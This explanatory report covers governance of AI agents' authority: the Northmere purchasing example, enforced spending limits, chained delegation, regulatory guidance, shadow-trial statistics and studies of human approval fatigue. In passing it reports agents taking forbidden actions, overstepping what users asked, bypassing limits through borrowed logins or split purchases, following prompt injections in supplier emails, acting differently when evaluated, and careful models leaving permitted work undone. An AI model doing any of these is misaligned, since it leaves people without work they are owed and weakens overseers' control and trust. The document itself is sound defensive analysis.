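An agent can gain real authority without approving anything. Suppose Northmere lets its agent make recommendations but leaves every decision to the plant manager. A bearing fails, and the agent offers him three options: $12,000 for a bearing delivered tomorrow, $9,000 for one delivered on Monday, or $7,000 for a reconditioned one. He compares them carefully and chooses the second.

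The scheduler would probably have suggested a fourth option, which was to make something else on that line and buy nothing until the next regular order. The agent left it out because it had access to the suppliers' catalogues but not to the production schedule. The plant manager made a real choice, as the record shows, but the agent had already decided that Northmere would buy a bearing. The scheduler can no longer stop an order, although nobody decided to remove that power.

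The plant manager can resist this if he knows enough to notice what the agent's list leaves out, but a neat list gives him less reason to find out more. The subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's model has a favourite project, but the agent can steer the manager's choice without one, through the data it can reach and the goal someone gave it.

Small changes can move an AI agent from advising to acting. Holmström (2026), in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, describes an agent that drafts replies to customers' billing questions. At first an employee reviews and sends each draft. Then someone adds a button that sends the draft with one click, or lets the agent send replies in cases considered routine. Each change looks like an interface improvement but also changes who speaks for the company. Holmström warns against inferring authority from competence, because an agent that summarizes an account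 well may still mishandle a claim of financial hardship in the same message. The article is conceptual and doesn't measure how often this happens.

Park points out that the company doesn't fully control the recommendations either. The vendor trains the model toward certain values before selling access to it, and the customer's instructions can shift its recommendations only within the range that this training leaves. To measure how firmly a model favours an option, Park calculates how far its behaviour would have to move before it was equally likely to recommend the alternative. If the model recommends its usual option with probability p under neutral wording, the distance is

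−½ ln(4p(1 − p)).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare probability distributions, is 0.51 when p is 90%, 1.61 when p is 99%, and 2.76 when p is 99.9%. A model that strongly favors one option is therefore much harder to shift toward another, even if the company has a good reason to do so.

Park tested this with 20 two-option business scenarios, using models from OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as a Llama model from Meta both before and after such training. After training, the Llama model was much less able to change its recommendation when the circumstances justified it, and the leading commercial models were at least as rigid. Vendors have good reasons for some of this rigidity, since the same training prevents harmful recommendations. But it also lets a vendor, which appears nowhere in Northmere's delegation schedule, influence which options the plant manager sees.

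### What carries over from ERP, workflow systems and RPA

Companies had to answer some questions about authority before earlier software would run, even if their answers were wrong or out of date. An agent can run with far fewer answers. If Northmere gives an agent a broad login and rewards it for finishing orders, the agent is more likely than a bot to hide the scheduler's role, because it can keep working without a rule. If the company withholds access and has someone investigate each question, the agent may expose more hidden authority than a bot would, including in cases that nobody thought to write a rule for.

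Agent records have almost the same limits as event logs. An agent's record can show every file it opened, but not the phone call a buyer made before writing to it. Buyers who find the agent slow might settle matters with the scheduler first and then send the agent only the requests she supports. The printers got around their workflow system in a similar way. If buyers did this, Northmere would have a detailed record of the agent's work but no record of the requests the scheduler refused.

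The lesson from Phoenix also applies to agents, because no agent has the power to settle a dispute between two departments or change a negotiated pay rule. An agent may hide the dispute by consistently applying one department's view. Segregation of duties still requires independent information, because two agents that rely on the same outdated wiki can approve each other's mistakes, just as two payment bots can.

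The evidence on rigid software applies only partly to agents. An agent could be more flexible than Pittsburgh's order-entry system, for example by starting to prepare a drug when it learns that a child is on the way, but the hospital would then have to decide whether to allow that. The careful models in Zhao and Lin's tests, however, left permitted work undone. Every unnecessary stop takes an employee's time, so managers will be under pressure to reduce stops, including the ones that would have led them to the scheduler.

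The studies of ERP, workflow systems and RPA mostly followed real organizations, some for years, whereas much of the evidence on agents comes from invented tasks. Zhang and colleagues limited each of their tasks to five minutes. Employees had no time to develop habits around the agent, and nobody's job depended on the answer.

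## Setting and widening an agent's authority

A company that wants fewer interruptions can start an agent on decisions that rarely raise a question and add harder ones if it performs well. Northmere's buyers place about 2,000 orders a month for standard parts costing up to $500, such as seals, filters and bolts. Nobody disputes who approves these orders, most mistakes cost little, and a trial would produce results within weeks. Urgent orders are a worse place to start on all three counts.

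| Step | What Northmere does |
|---|---|
| 1. Choose a class of decisions | Picks orders of up to $500 for standard parts from existing suppliers |
| 2. Name an accountable person | Names the purchasing manager, and a substitute for when she is away |
| 3. Set limits and stopping conditions | Allows $500 an order and $25,000 a day; sends an order to a buyer if the price has risen by more than 10% |
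| 4. Enforce the limits | Sets the purchasing system to reject any order outside them |
| 5. Run in shadow | Has the agent propose decisions on real orders while buyers still make them, and compares the two |
| 6. Launch narrowly | Starts with Plant 2 and a limit of $200 |
| 7. Widen or withdraw | Reviews the results each month and changes one limit at a time |

The purchasing manager comes before the limits in these steps because she will have to answer for them. Some stopping conditions should halt a single order, such as the 10% price rise. Others should halt the agent altogether, such as a second wrong approval in a month or an attempt to use a login nobody gave it. The buyers then need enough time to take over the ordering again. Phoenix's executives skipped the equivalent of step 6 when they cancelled the pilot.

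Northmere should also keep a dated record of each change. Buiting's University of Groningen thesis, *Governing Delegated Authority in Agentic AI* (2026), proposes a versioned document for this purpose, covering what the agent may do, what is out of bounds, who is accountable, and which changes require a new review. Without such a record, people can keep giving an agent new tools until its role no longer matches the original approval on file.

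### How much to write down first

Northmere could complete its delegation schedule for every kind of decision before starting any agent, which is close to what Shariff recommends. Or it could write a minimum schedule, covering only the decisions it is handing over to agents and any others that are costly, irreversible or disputed. Suppose purchasing involves 200 kinds of decision, and each takes six hours to investigate and settle. The full schedule would take 1,200 hours. A minimum schedule with 30 entries would take 180 hours, or somewhat more, because it would include the disputed decisions, which take longest to settle.

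The full schedule is worth the effort when several agents work across departments. Administrators can't see that one agent can both create suppliers and pay them unless both permissions are on record. The full schedule also suits companies whose regulators may ask who had authority over a decision made months earlier. But parts of a long schedule may be out of date before anyone finishes it, and teams that wait too long may start experimenting without approval, as some teams described in the AWS interviews did.

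A minimum schedule is quicker, and the agent's questions can show the company what to add. But it works only if every unlisted decision goes to a person. Otherwise, each omission gives the agent more authority. A minimum schedule can also miss hidden authority, because a decision may not look disputed until someone investigates it. At Northmere, for example, nobody had complained about urgent orders before the inventory.

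"Irreversible" needs interpretation too. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind argue for stricter controls on tasks that nobody can undo. For example, they count deleting a database and sending an external email as irreversible, but drafting the email as reversible. By that standard, an agent that emails its orders to suppliers does something irreversible 2,000 times a month. Northmere would do better to consider both whether an action is irreversible and how much a mistake would cost.

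For most companies, the minimum is the better place to start, provided they thoroughly investigate the chosen class of decisions. At Northmere, this means asking buyers whom they phone before ordering a $300 seal, even if the written rule seems clear.

### The MIT CISR matrix

A framework from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research (CISR) can help a company choose which decisions to hand over to agents. *Designing Decision Rights for AI* (Sebastian, Weill and colleagues, June 2026) classifies decisions by ambiguity and risk. Ambiguity is low when the data clearly determine the answer, and high when several answers are reasonable. Risk is low when a mistake has little effect and people can reverse it. The framework draws on 30 interviews with executives, but all its examples come from One New Zealand, a telecommunications company that had more than 50 agents in operation in early 2026.

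| Type of decision | Ambiguity | Risk | Division of work | One New Zealand's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | AI decides; a process owner watches for patterns | Selecting customers for a marketing campaign |
| Consequential | Low | High | AI acts within strict limits; people monitor it and handle exceptions | Upgrading a customer's plan |
| Exploratory | High | Low | AI generates options; people judge and revise them | Ideas and content for campaigns |
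| Strategic | High | High | People define the problem and lead the decision; AI supplies analysis | Balancing demand and capacity in the network |

In the routine example, an agent turns a marketer's request into a database query. This has cut the time needed to select customers by 60%. Marketing teams still review the selection before a campaign starts, though they may give the agent more autonomy as their confidence grows. For consequential decisions, the company's leaders set a rule that the company must never get a customer's price wrong, and they use it to decide which customer interactions to automate and which need a person. New agents start with small groups of customers.

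One New Zealand does not deploy an agent without a named business owner. The chief financial officer owned an agent that reconciles financial records, while a finance leader on the AI team developed it and managed it day today. The agent therefore had an owner with authority over the work and a manager who understood both the finance and the software.

Sebastian and colleagues also divide each decision into framing the problem, acting on it, and learning from the result. When Northmere's agent offered the plant manager three bearings, it had already framed the problem. Under the matrix, people should frame the problem when a decision is both ambiguous and risky.

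The matrix depends on someone classifying decisions correctly. Anyone who read only Northmere's log would think urgent orders were unambiguous, because the plant managers approved every one. Decisions can also move between categories. Marketing teams at One New Zealand first used agents to create content and are now developing campaigns that agents run from start to finish. Sebastian and colleagues regard this as a shift from exploratory to strategic decisions.

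The One New Zealand account shows that a company can work this way with dozens of agents. It includes no comparison with companies that allocate decisions differently, so we can't tell from it whether the matrix reduced mistakes.

### Why the payment tool needs its own limit

Instructing Northmere's agent never to spend more than $500 on an order may not stop it from doing so, because everything else the language model reads also affects what it does, including suppliers' emails and invoices. One of these could contain a prompt injection, a malicious instruction hidden in ordinary material. The agent could also misread an amount by mistake. In Zhao and Lin's tests, which relied only on the model's judgement to prevent a forbidden action, models took that action in 12% of runs.

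A limit in the payment tool, by contrast, applies however the agent arrived at its request. The tool compares the requested amount with $500 and refuses anything higher. Ibrahim and Li (2026) argue in *Overlaying Governance* that instructions alone can't reliably stop prompt injection once an agent has powerful tools, and that companies should build the limits into the surrounding system. A spending limit is the strongest case for putting a rule in software because it is exact and needs no judgement.

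The limit has to cover total spending as well as single orders, or the agent could split a large purchase to stay under it, as a human buyer can. The tool also has to be the agent's only way to spend money. If the agent can find an employee's login to a supplier's website, it could bypass the $500 limit. The agent must not supply any fact that determines its limit, such as whether an order is urgent.

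The instructions should still state the limit, so that the agent refers a $700 order to a buyer instead of trying it repeatedly. Other rules have to stay in the instructions because the tool can't check them. For example, the tool can verify that a seal costs $300 but not that the plant needs one.

### Conditions, deadlines and chains of agents

A company can restrict a delegation in ways other than an amount. Ibrahim and Li define several types, which Northmere could combine.

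| Delegation | Meaning | Example at Northmere |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | Valid only while a stated condition holds | The agent may order only while it can read current stock levels |
| Time-limited | Valid only until a set time | The agent's permission ends on December 31 |
| Depth-limited | Recipients may pass it on only a set number of times | The agent may use a second agent, which may not use a third |
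| Group | Valid only if several people authorize it | The purchasing manager and finance director must both agree to add a supplier |

With a depth limit of K = 0, the agent can't pass its authority on, and K = 1 allows one further agent. The limit matters because agents often divide up their work. Northmere's purchasing agent might ask another agent to compare prices and place the order, and that agent might call on a third.

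Authority must not grow along such a chain. If A₀ is the set of actions open to the person at the start, and A₁ to Aₙ are the sets that each successive delegation allows, the last agent may take only the actions in all of them:

A₀ ∩ A₁ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ.

Suppose a buyer at Northmere may order any part for up to $5,000. She delegates standard parts up to $500 to the purchasing agent, which delegates bearings up to $300 to a second agent for one hour. During that hour, the second agent may buy a $250 bearing, but not a $250 filter or a $400 bearing. If another department has given it a $1,000 limit for a different job, that limit doesn't apply to this one.

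Spending limits need an additional rule, because several agents can each stay within a limit and together exceed it. If the purchasing agent may spend $25,000 a day and authorizes three other agents to spend $25,000 each, those three could spend $75,000. The payment tool should count all the agents' orders against the same $25,000.

In Ibrahim and Li's scheme, software checks the chain every time an agent tries to act. In one example, Bob, who may read the documents in an engineering folder, delegates that access to an agent for an hour. The agent can read them only while the delegation is valid and the agent is running in a session that someone has assigned to engineering. If either condition fails, the agent loses access but Bob keeps his. Current access tokens, the digital passes that software presents to other software, handle this less well because their contents don't change after they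 are issued.

The scheme can't always determine which of two delegations is narrower. "Bearings at Plant 1" and "any part under $300" overlap, but neither contains the other, so each company has to define its own ordering. A chain of delegations must also start with a person who holds the relevant permission. Northmere's delegation schedule mistakenly gives its scheduler no permission over purchasing, so software that enforced it would trace an urgent order's authority to the plant manager and leave the scheduler out.

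Smaller limits reduce the damage from a misunderstanding but don't prevent one. Tomašev and colleagues warn that each agent in a long chain may carry out a safe-looking request without checking that it still serves the original purpose. "Keep line 3 running" could become "buy a bearing" and then "buy the cheapest bearing". This risk is another reason to keep chains short. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to challenge an ambiguous request or ask a person to verify it.

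### Official guidance from NIST, Singapore and Canada

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still working out how its advice on logins and permissions should apply to agents. In February 2026 it published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. NIST asked, among other questions, whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for a task, and how to issue and revoke its credentials. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to the programme entry for Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), a NIST talk scheduled for November.

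In August, NIST's post *Back to the Future* drew on those responses and recommended that each agent have its own identity and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it, instead of borrowing an employee's login. Credentials should be short-lived and cover only what the task needs. A token left in a configuration file lets anyone who finds it act as the agent until it expires, so a ten-minute lifetime gives a thief little time to use it. The post also discusses emerging specifications designed to reduce authority as agents pass it on.

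NIST expects existing standards to be the foundation, so companies can start without waiting for new ones. In September it completed more general guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, and in October it published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, the second post in its series on agents. It plans further publications and an online resource hub.

Singapore has come closer to a complete procedure. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched a governance framework for agents on January 22, 2026. The digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, calls it the first of its kind. Fintech News Singapore reports that the framework advises organizations to choose suitable tasks, limit agents' autonomy, restrict them to approved services, and require human approval for certain actions, especially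 irreversible ones such as payments.

IMDA updated the framework on May 20. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) says the new version covers multi-agent systems, third-party agents, and automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily). Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI* says the update drew on responses from more than 60 organizations and added more than ten real deployments.

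Singapore's advice to have people approve payments partly conflicts with NIST's warning about consent fatigue, in which people who receive too many requests click "allow" without thinking. Northmere's purchasing manager could hardly give 2,000 small orders a month individual attention. She could instead approve each new supplier herself and let the agent place repeat orders under the limit. NIST also mentions "flight plans", in which a person approves a set of actions in advance. This requires fewer clicks, but someone still has to read the plan.

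The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security is more cautious about which work to hand over to agents. Its *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) says that agents can automate repetitive, well-defined, low-risk tasks but bring additional risks. Northmere's small orders are that kind of task, but its urgent orders are not.

### What 300 correct decisions prove

Suppose Northmere's agent makes 300 independent shadow decisions on small orders and approves none wrongly. If its true rate of wrong approvals is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

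p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

With no wrong approvals in the trial, the 95% upper bound on the agent's error rate is nearly 1%. The true rate may be much lower, but the trial can't rule out a rate that high. At 2,000 orders a month, 1% means 20 wrong approvals. One wrong approval in the trial would have raised the bound to about 1.57%, or 31 a month.

Whether 20 errors are acceptable depends on what they cost. If a wrong approval costs Northmere an average of $150 in return fees and staff time, 20 cost $3,000. If the agent saves the buyers three minutes an order, it frees 100 hours a month, worth $4,000 at $40 an hour. Northmere would be $1,000 ahead before paying for the agent. At $250 an error, it would lose $1,000. Some rare errors could also cost far more than the average. If one wrong seal stopped a line, at the finance department's figure of $20,000, it would cancel out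 five months of saved staff time.

To bring the bound down to 0.1%, Northmere would need about 3,000 clean decisions, which it could collect from small orders in about six weeks. Collecting evidence on urgent orders would take much longer. Buyers consider only about 180 of those requests a year, so even 300 shadow decisions would take 20 months. The most costly decisions are often the rarest, so a company may have to keep people in charge of them because it can't gather enough evidence.

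The 300 decisions also have to include requests that the agent should refuse. An agent that approved everything would make no wrong approvals if every request were sound. Suppose 5% of requests are bad, so the trial contains 15 and the agent refuses them all. The 95% upper bound on its chance of approving a bad request is then

1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 18%.

With 100 bad requests a month, that allows 18 wrong approvals, close to the earlier figure. If a new buyer or a supplier's mistake doubles the number of bad requests, it allows 36. The 1% bound then no longer applies, even though the agent hasn't changed, because the bound was calculated for the mix of requests in the trial.

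Changing the model weakens the inference more directly, because the 300 decisions came from the old model. The new model may be better on average and still fail on an invoice layout that the old one read correctly. Northmere should repeat at least part of the shadow run whenever the vendor changes the model or someone changes the agent's instructions, tools or data. It can save the old cases and test the new version on them first, but it also needs new cases, because developers may have tuned the agent to the old ones.

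Orders from the same supplier may not be independent tests of the agent. Suppose the 300 orders come from 30 suppliers, ten from each, and the agent reads each supplier's documents either always correctly or always wrongly. Northmere then has only 30 independent tests, and the upper bound rises to 9.5%. Northmere should therefore spread the trial over many suppliers, weeks and plants.

The company must also decide what counts as a wrong decision. If it compares the agent's decisions with those of an approver who approves everything without review, an agent that does the same will get a perfect score. Buyers should decide before they see the agent's proposal, and someone who knows the work should examine the disagreements. For urgent orders, that person would be the scheduler, and the agent would have to receive each request before a buyer phoned the scheduler.

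Even a careful shadow run can't show how people will react to the agent, because its decisions have no effect. Once the agent is live, buyers may learn which descriptions get requests approved, and suppliers may learn how large a price rise it accepts. The agent's own behaviour could change too. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which models detected that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour. Northmere's narrow launch at Plant 2 is partly a test for these effects, at a limit where mistakes cost little.

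### Widening in steps or continuously

After a successful launch at Plant 2, Northmere might raise the limit there from $200 to $500, then add Plant 1. Making both changes at once would make it harder to find the cause if errors increased. Each step also brings in cases that the live agent hasn't handled, so a good record with $150 filters is only partial evidence about $450 ones. The purchasing manager can withdraw authority on much weaker evidence than she needs to widen it, because a needless pause takes up only some of the buyers' time.

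Dixon's Bayesian policy would adjust authority continuously instead. It combines the AI system's recommendation with one from an independently validated process, the reference:

decision = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation.

The weight α, between 0 and 1, is how much authority the organization gives the AI. The policy updates its estimate of conditions as new evidence arrives, and sets α based on the predicted consequences. It accounts for the AI's track record and how serious an error would be, without taking the AI's reported confidence as proof that it is reliable.

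If Northmere's agent recommends stocking 40 bearings, the existing formula recommends 20, and α is 0.25, the company stocks 25. This works well for quantities but not for order approvals, because Northmere must either approve an order or reject it. The company could apply the idea more loosely by using the evidence to set the share of orders the agent handles, but that isn't the policy Dixon tested.

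Dixon compared the policy with five simpler ones in simulations. His policy did best when the AI system was fragile, improving or consistently good. When the system was persistently poor, a simpler rule that moved decisions straight toward the reference did better. The comparison somewhat favours Dixon's policy, since he judged all six by the objective it tries to maximize. He also tested it on historical market data, since a financial firm may already have a reference model to compare with.

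For 300 clean decisions, a basic Bayesian calculation that initially treats every error rate as equally likely gives almost the same 1% bound. The approaches differ more afterwards, because Dixon's policy can reduce authority as soon as the evidence worsens, whereas a monthly review might leave a failing agent in place for weeks. But Dixon's policy needs a steady supply of reference recommendations, so buyers at Northmere would have to keep judging a sample of orders independently, which would use up some of the time the agent saves. A fixed set of steps with a similar sample is probably enough for small orders, and is much easier to explain to the buyers.

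### Which proposals have organizations tried?

Organizations have tried the simplest parts of this procedure more than the rest. The telecom company One New Zealand uses named owners, limits and gradual launches, and Singapore's updated framework includes case studies of organizations that have applied its recommendations. The law firm Rajah & Tann explains in *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* that the case studies are meant to show other organizations how to apply them too. Cases chosen for that purpose are unlikely to include many failures.

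Buiting designed a fuller arrangement with the Dutch branch of CGI, an IT services company. She applied it on paper to a deployment described elsewhere, checked how well it fitted CGI, and asked practitioners for their views; six completed a questionnaire. The practitioners found it coherent, but many of the organizational arrangements it depends on were only partly in place. Nobody has yet shown what happens when a company runs agents under it.

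The more technical proposals have been tested less in ordinary work. Ibrahim and Li offer mathematical proofs and measure how fast their permission checks run on large synthetic datasets. This is useful evidence that software could enforce such rules, but it doesn't show that a company could write them correctly. Dixon's policy has run only in simulations and on past market data.

*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* proposes a score for how independently an agent works and tests it in a simulated supply chain where each company orders stock from the one above it. Higher autonomy tended to help companies far from the final customer and harm those closer, though the overall link with costs was weak. If real supply chains behave similarly, a limit that works for Northmere's purchasing could be wrong for one of its distributors.

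## Checking that human approval still works

Northmere's purchasing agent sends an order to a buyer when the price has risen by more than 10%. This protects the company only if the buyer understands the request and has the authority to approve it, and a recorded approval doesn't guarantee either.

### Citibank's $894 million payment

In 2020 Citibank administered a large loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. On August 11 it intended to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. Instead it sent them nearly $894 million, most of it the bank's own money, and so repaid a loan that was not due until 2023.

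After a trial, Judge Jesse Furman of the federal district court in Manhattan set out how this happened, and the appeals court kept the substance of his findings in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022). In Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, the easiest way to pay the interest was to enter the whole loan as repaid and direct the principal to an internal "wash account", so it never left the bank. To do this, an employee had to set three fields, labelled "principal", "front" and "fund".

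Citibank required three people to handle such a payment. One contractor entered it, a second contractor checked it, and a senior manager at the bank approved it. The first contractor set only the "principal" field. All three believed this was enough to keep the principal inside the bank, contrary to the software's instructions. When the manager approved the payment, he wrote that the principal was going to the wash account. Flexcube displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, but the warning did not include the amount, and the three expected some money to leave because they were paying interest.

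Each had the authority to do his part, and they acted in the right order, so neither a segregation-of-duties check nor the event log would have revealed the mistake.

Some lenders returned the money, but ten asset managers kept about $500 million, and Furman ruled that they could. The appeals court reversed his ruling in September 2022 (East & Partners, *Citi Wins Errant Revlon Wire Transfer Appeal*, 2022). By December, the bank had settled with all ten (Law360, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*, 2022).

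### Pay approvals under section 34

Section 34 of Canada's *Financial Administration Act* (1985) bars the federal government from making a payment until an authorized person certifies, for example, that the work has been done and the price is right. For payments that aren't for goods or services, that person confirms that the recipient is entitled to the money, according to the Government of Canada's *Account Verification*. Section 32 covers the earlier commitment to spend, and section 33 covers the release of the money.

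The certifier for a federal employee's pay is usually the employee's manager, who approves requests such as overtime in the Phoenix system. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada found that Phoenix's executives removed or deferred some functions before launch, including emails telling employees that a pay request needed action from them. The Government of Canada's *Phoenix for section 34 managers* requires managers to check their lists of pending requests every day because Phoenix doesn't notify them.

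The defence department added its own reminder in 2022. Every two weeks, managers get a notice of requests that have waited more than 14 days, according to Defence Stories' *Civilian Section 34 managers* (2022). The article also urges managers to understand each request before approving it. The reminder helps people get paid on time, but it tracks only how late requests are, so a manager can clear the list by approving everything on it.

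Phoenix also depends on employees to keep their manager's name up to date, even when they move to a temporary assignment. If an employee forgets, a request may go to someone who no longer supervises her. Under the Government of Canada's *Authentication of section 34 of the Financial Administration Act*, each department appoints a "trusted source" who first verifies the manager's authority and signature on pay requests sent to the pay centre on a form. This check can confirm who signed the form, but not whether the manager read it.

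In 2024 the federal employment department published an audit of pay actions from 2021 and 2022. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Audit of Departmental Payroll Administration* concluded that the right people generally approved pay, but found these exceptions among the transactions it tested:

- In 10%, the manager who gave the section 34 certification did not have the delegated authority to do so.
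- In 12%, there was a section 32 problem. Either the manager lacked authority or a document showing advance approval of overtime was missing.
- In 4%, the manager lacked the required authority over human resources matters, in this case requests for vacation.

These percentages can't be added, because one transaction may have had more than one problem. They are also hard to generalize, because the department did not publish the number of transactions it tested. If it tested 50, a 10% result would be compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 21%. With 200, the range would be about 7% to 15%. The department's finance branch had found a 7.6% error rate in its own analysis of section 34 approvals for overtime and labour time in 2022–23, which makes it less likely that the 10% was a fluke. Neither figure shows how many employees got the wrong pay, since a manager without authority can approve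 a correct request.

The department had three rounds of checks that might have caught these approvals. The first two did not verify section 34 approval. In the third, after payment, staff tended to examine the employee's latest personnel action instead of the payment they had selected. In 38% of the samples, that action didn't need section 34 approval, so the check did not serve its purpose. Staff also rarely sampled riskier payments such as overtime.

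### How people approve an agent's requests

A manager might approve a few pay requests a week, but an agent can ask for approval hundreds of times a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans for whole tasks. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show that users have stopped reviewing them.

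Anthropic commissioned a study of 1,053 paid testers working on a coding task. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in the session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests. An automated check, in which a separate model judges each command, blocked 89% of the same commands.

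The testers had less reason to be careful than employees, because nothing of their own was at risk. Those who got through 50 requests may also have been clicking quickly from the start. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was making the automated check the default. Even so, a refusal rate this low is strong evidence that frequent requests alone provide little protection.

People who face only a few requests do better. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and spent 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, about eight seconds each.

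The information shown in an approval request also affects the decision. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who allows an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice data into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The agent is allowed to send files and to contact the auditor, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains. In their study, each of 80 volunteers saw one of four versions of the approval screen and made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests.

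| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

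Better information roughly halved the number of unsafe approvals but doubled the time per decision. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Ordinary work contains far fewer unsafe requests than this experiment did, so reviewers would have less reason to stay alert.

Poor approval requests have contributed to damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 31 of them, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. In 80 reports, the user had switched off approval.

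### Do reviewers become less careful?

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people over seven months as they repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Between reviewers' earlier and later reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first tenth and the last tenth of the reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything.

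Yu and colleagues favour habit as the explanation, but they did not measure the code's quality. If the agents improved, reviewers could reasonably approve more and comment less. Both may have happened, and a company that sees the same trend would have to test its reviewers to distinguish habit from a reasonable response to better code.

Software practitioners report a similar change in themselves. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write files, delete files or gain wider privileges. These answers are self-reported, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment might also have described themselves as careful.

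Experience may change how people supervise an agent as well as how closely. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions. Yet the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence that users catch dangerous actions, because the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or a correction, and another was that the agent was slow.

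### Every action, a sample or a limit

If Northmere asked a buyer to approve all 2,000 of the agent's small orders each month, the buyer's attention would probably fall long before the 2,000th order. Northmere would have enough time for the approvals. At 33 seconds each, the median for the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, they would take about 18 hours, and the agent saves about 100 hours of buyers' time.

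The buyer could instead spend five minutes on each of 100 randomly chosen orders, which is long enough to look up the price and ask why the plant needed the part. This would take about eight hours. But if 20 of the 2,000 orders are wrong, the sample will contain only one of them on average, and there is a 36% chance that it will contain none. Sampling is therefore a good way to estimate how often the agent goes wrong, but it is unlikely to stop a particular mistake, especially since the order has already gone out.

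The payment tool's limit applies to every order, but it can enforce only exact rules such as a maximum price. A model that checks each action, like Anthropic's, can handle vaguer cases but makes mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but misclassified the action as approved by the user. Deciding whether someone has authorized an action is evidently hard for software too, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

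A rule that sends a decision back to a person does not by itself limit what an agent can do. Yan let one group of participants set a standing rule for each kind of action an AI assistant might take (allow it, ask first or never do it). They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. When the assistant asked about an action that went beyond the task, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that had to decide on every action. As a result, the share of overreaching actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower. They may have assumed that their rules had already filtered the requests, but the study can't establish the reason.

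Northmere could therefore add a random sample of orders for human review, larger while the agent is new, to its spending limits and individual approval of new suppliers. Any request that a person still approves individually should show what the approver needs to judge it, including the total the company will pay.

### Testing the approvers

Northmere can check whether its approvals still work without asking approvers how careful they are. None of the following checks is enough alone.

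| Check | What Northmere looks at | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection rate | The share of requests each approver refuses | A low rate is fine if nearly all the requests are sound |
| Time per decision | The time between opening a request and approving it | A request can stay open while the approver does something else |
| Planted errors | How many deliberately wrong requests the approver catches | They cover only the mistakes that someone thought of |
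| Changes of job | Whether the approver held the right on the day of the approval | The staff directory may be out of date as well |
| Renewal of rights | Whether a manager has confirmed each right in the past six months | The manager may confirm the whole list without reading it |

Review times are especially easy to misread. In Yu and colleagues' study, the median time between when agents submitted code and when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, even as comments became rarer. The code was probably waiting in a longer queue. An approval two seconds after the reviewer opens a complicated request is more informative, because nobody could have read the request in that time.

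Planting errors comes closest to measuring how many real errors an approver misses. Suppose the purchasing manager slips 20 wrong requests into a buyer's work over several months, and the buyer catches 14. That suggests he catches about 70% of real errors of the same kind. If he also caught 14 real errors in those months, about 20 probably reached him (14 ÷ 0.7), and he missed about six.

Twenty tests give only a rough estimate of the buyer's catch rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%, so he might miss 2 to 11 of every 20 real errors. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, because any buyer would catch a $300 seal priced at $30,000.

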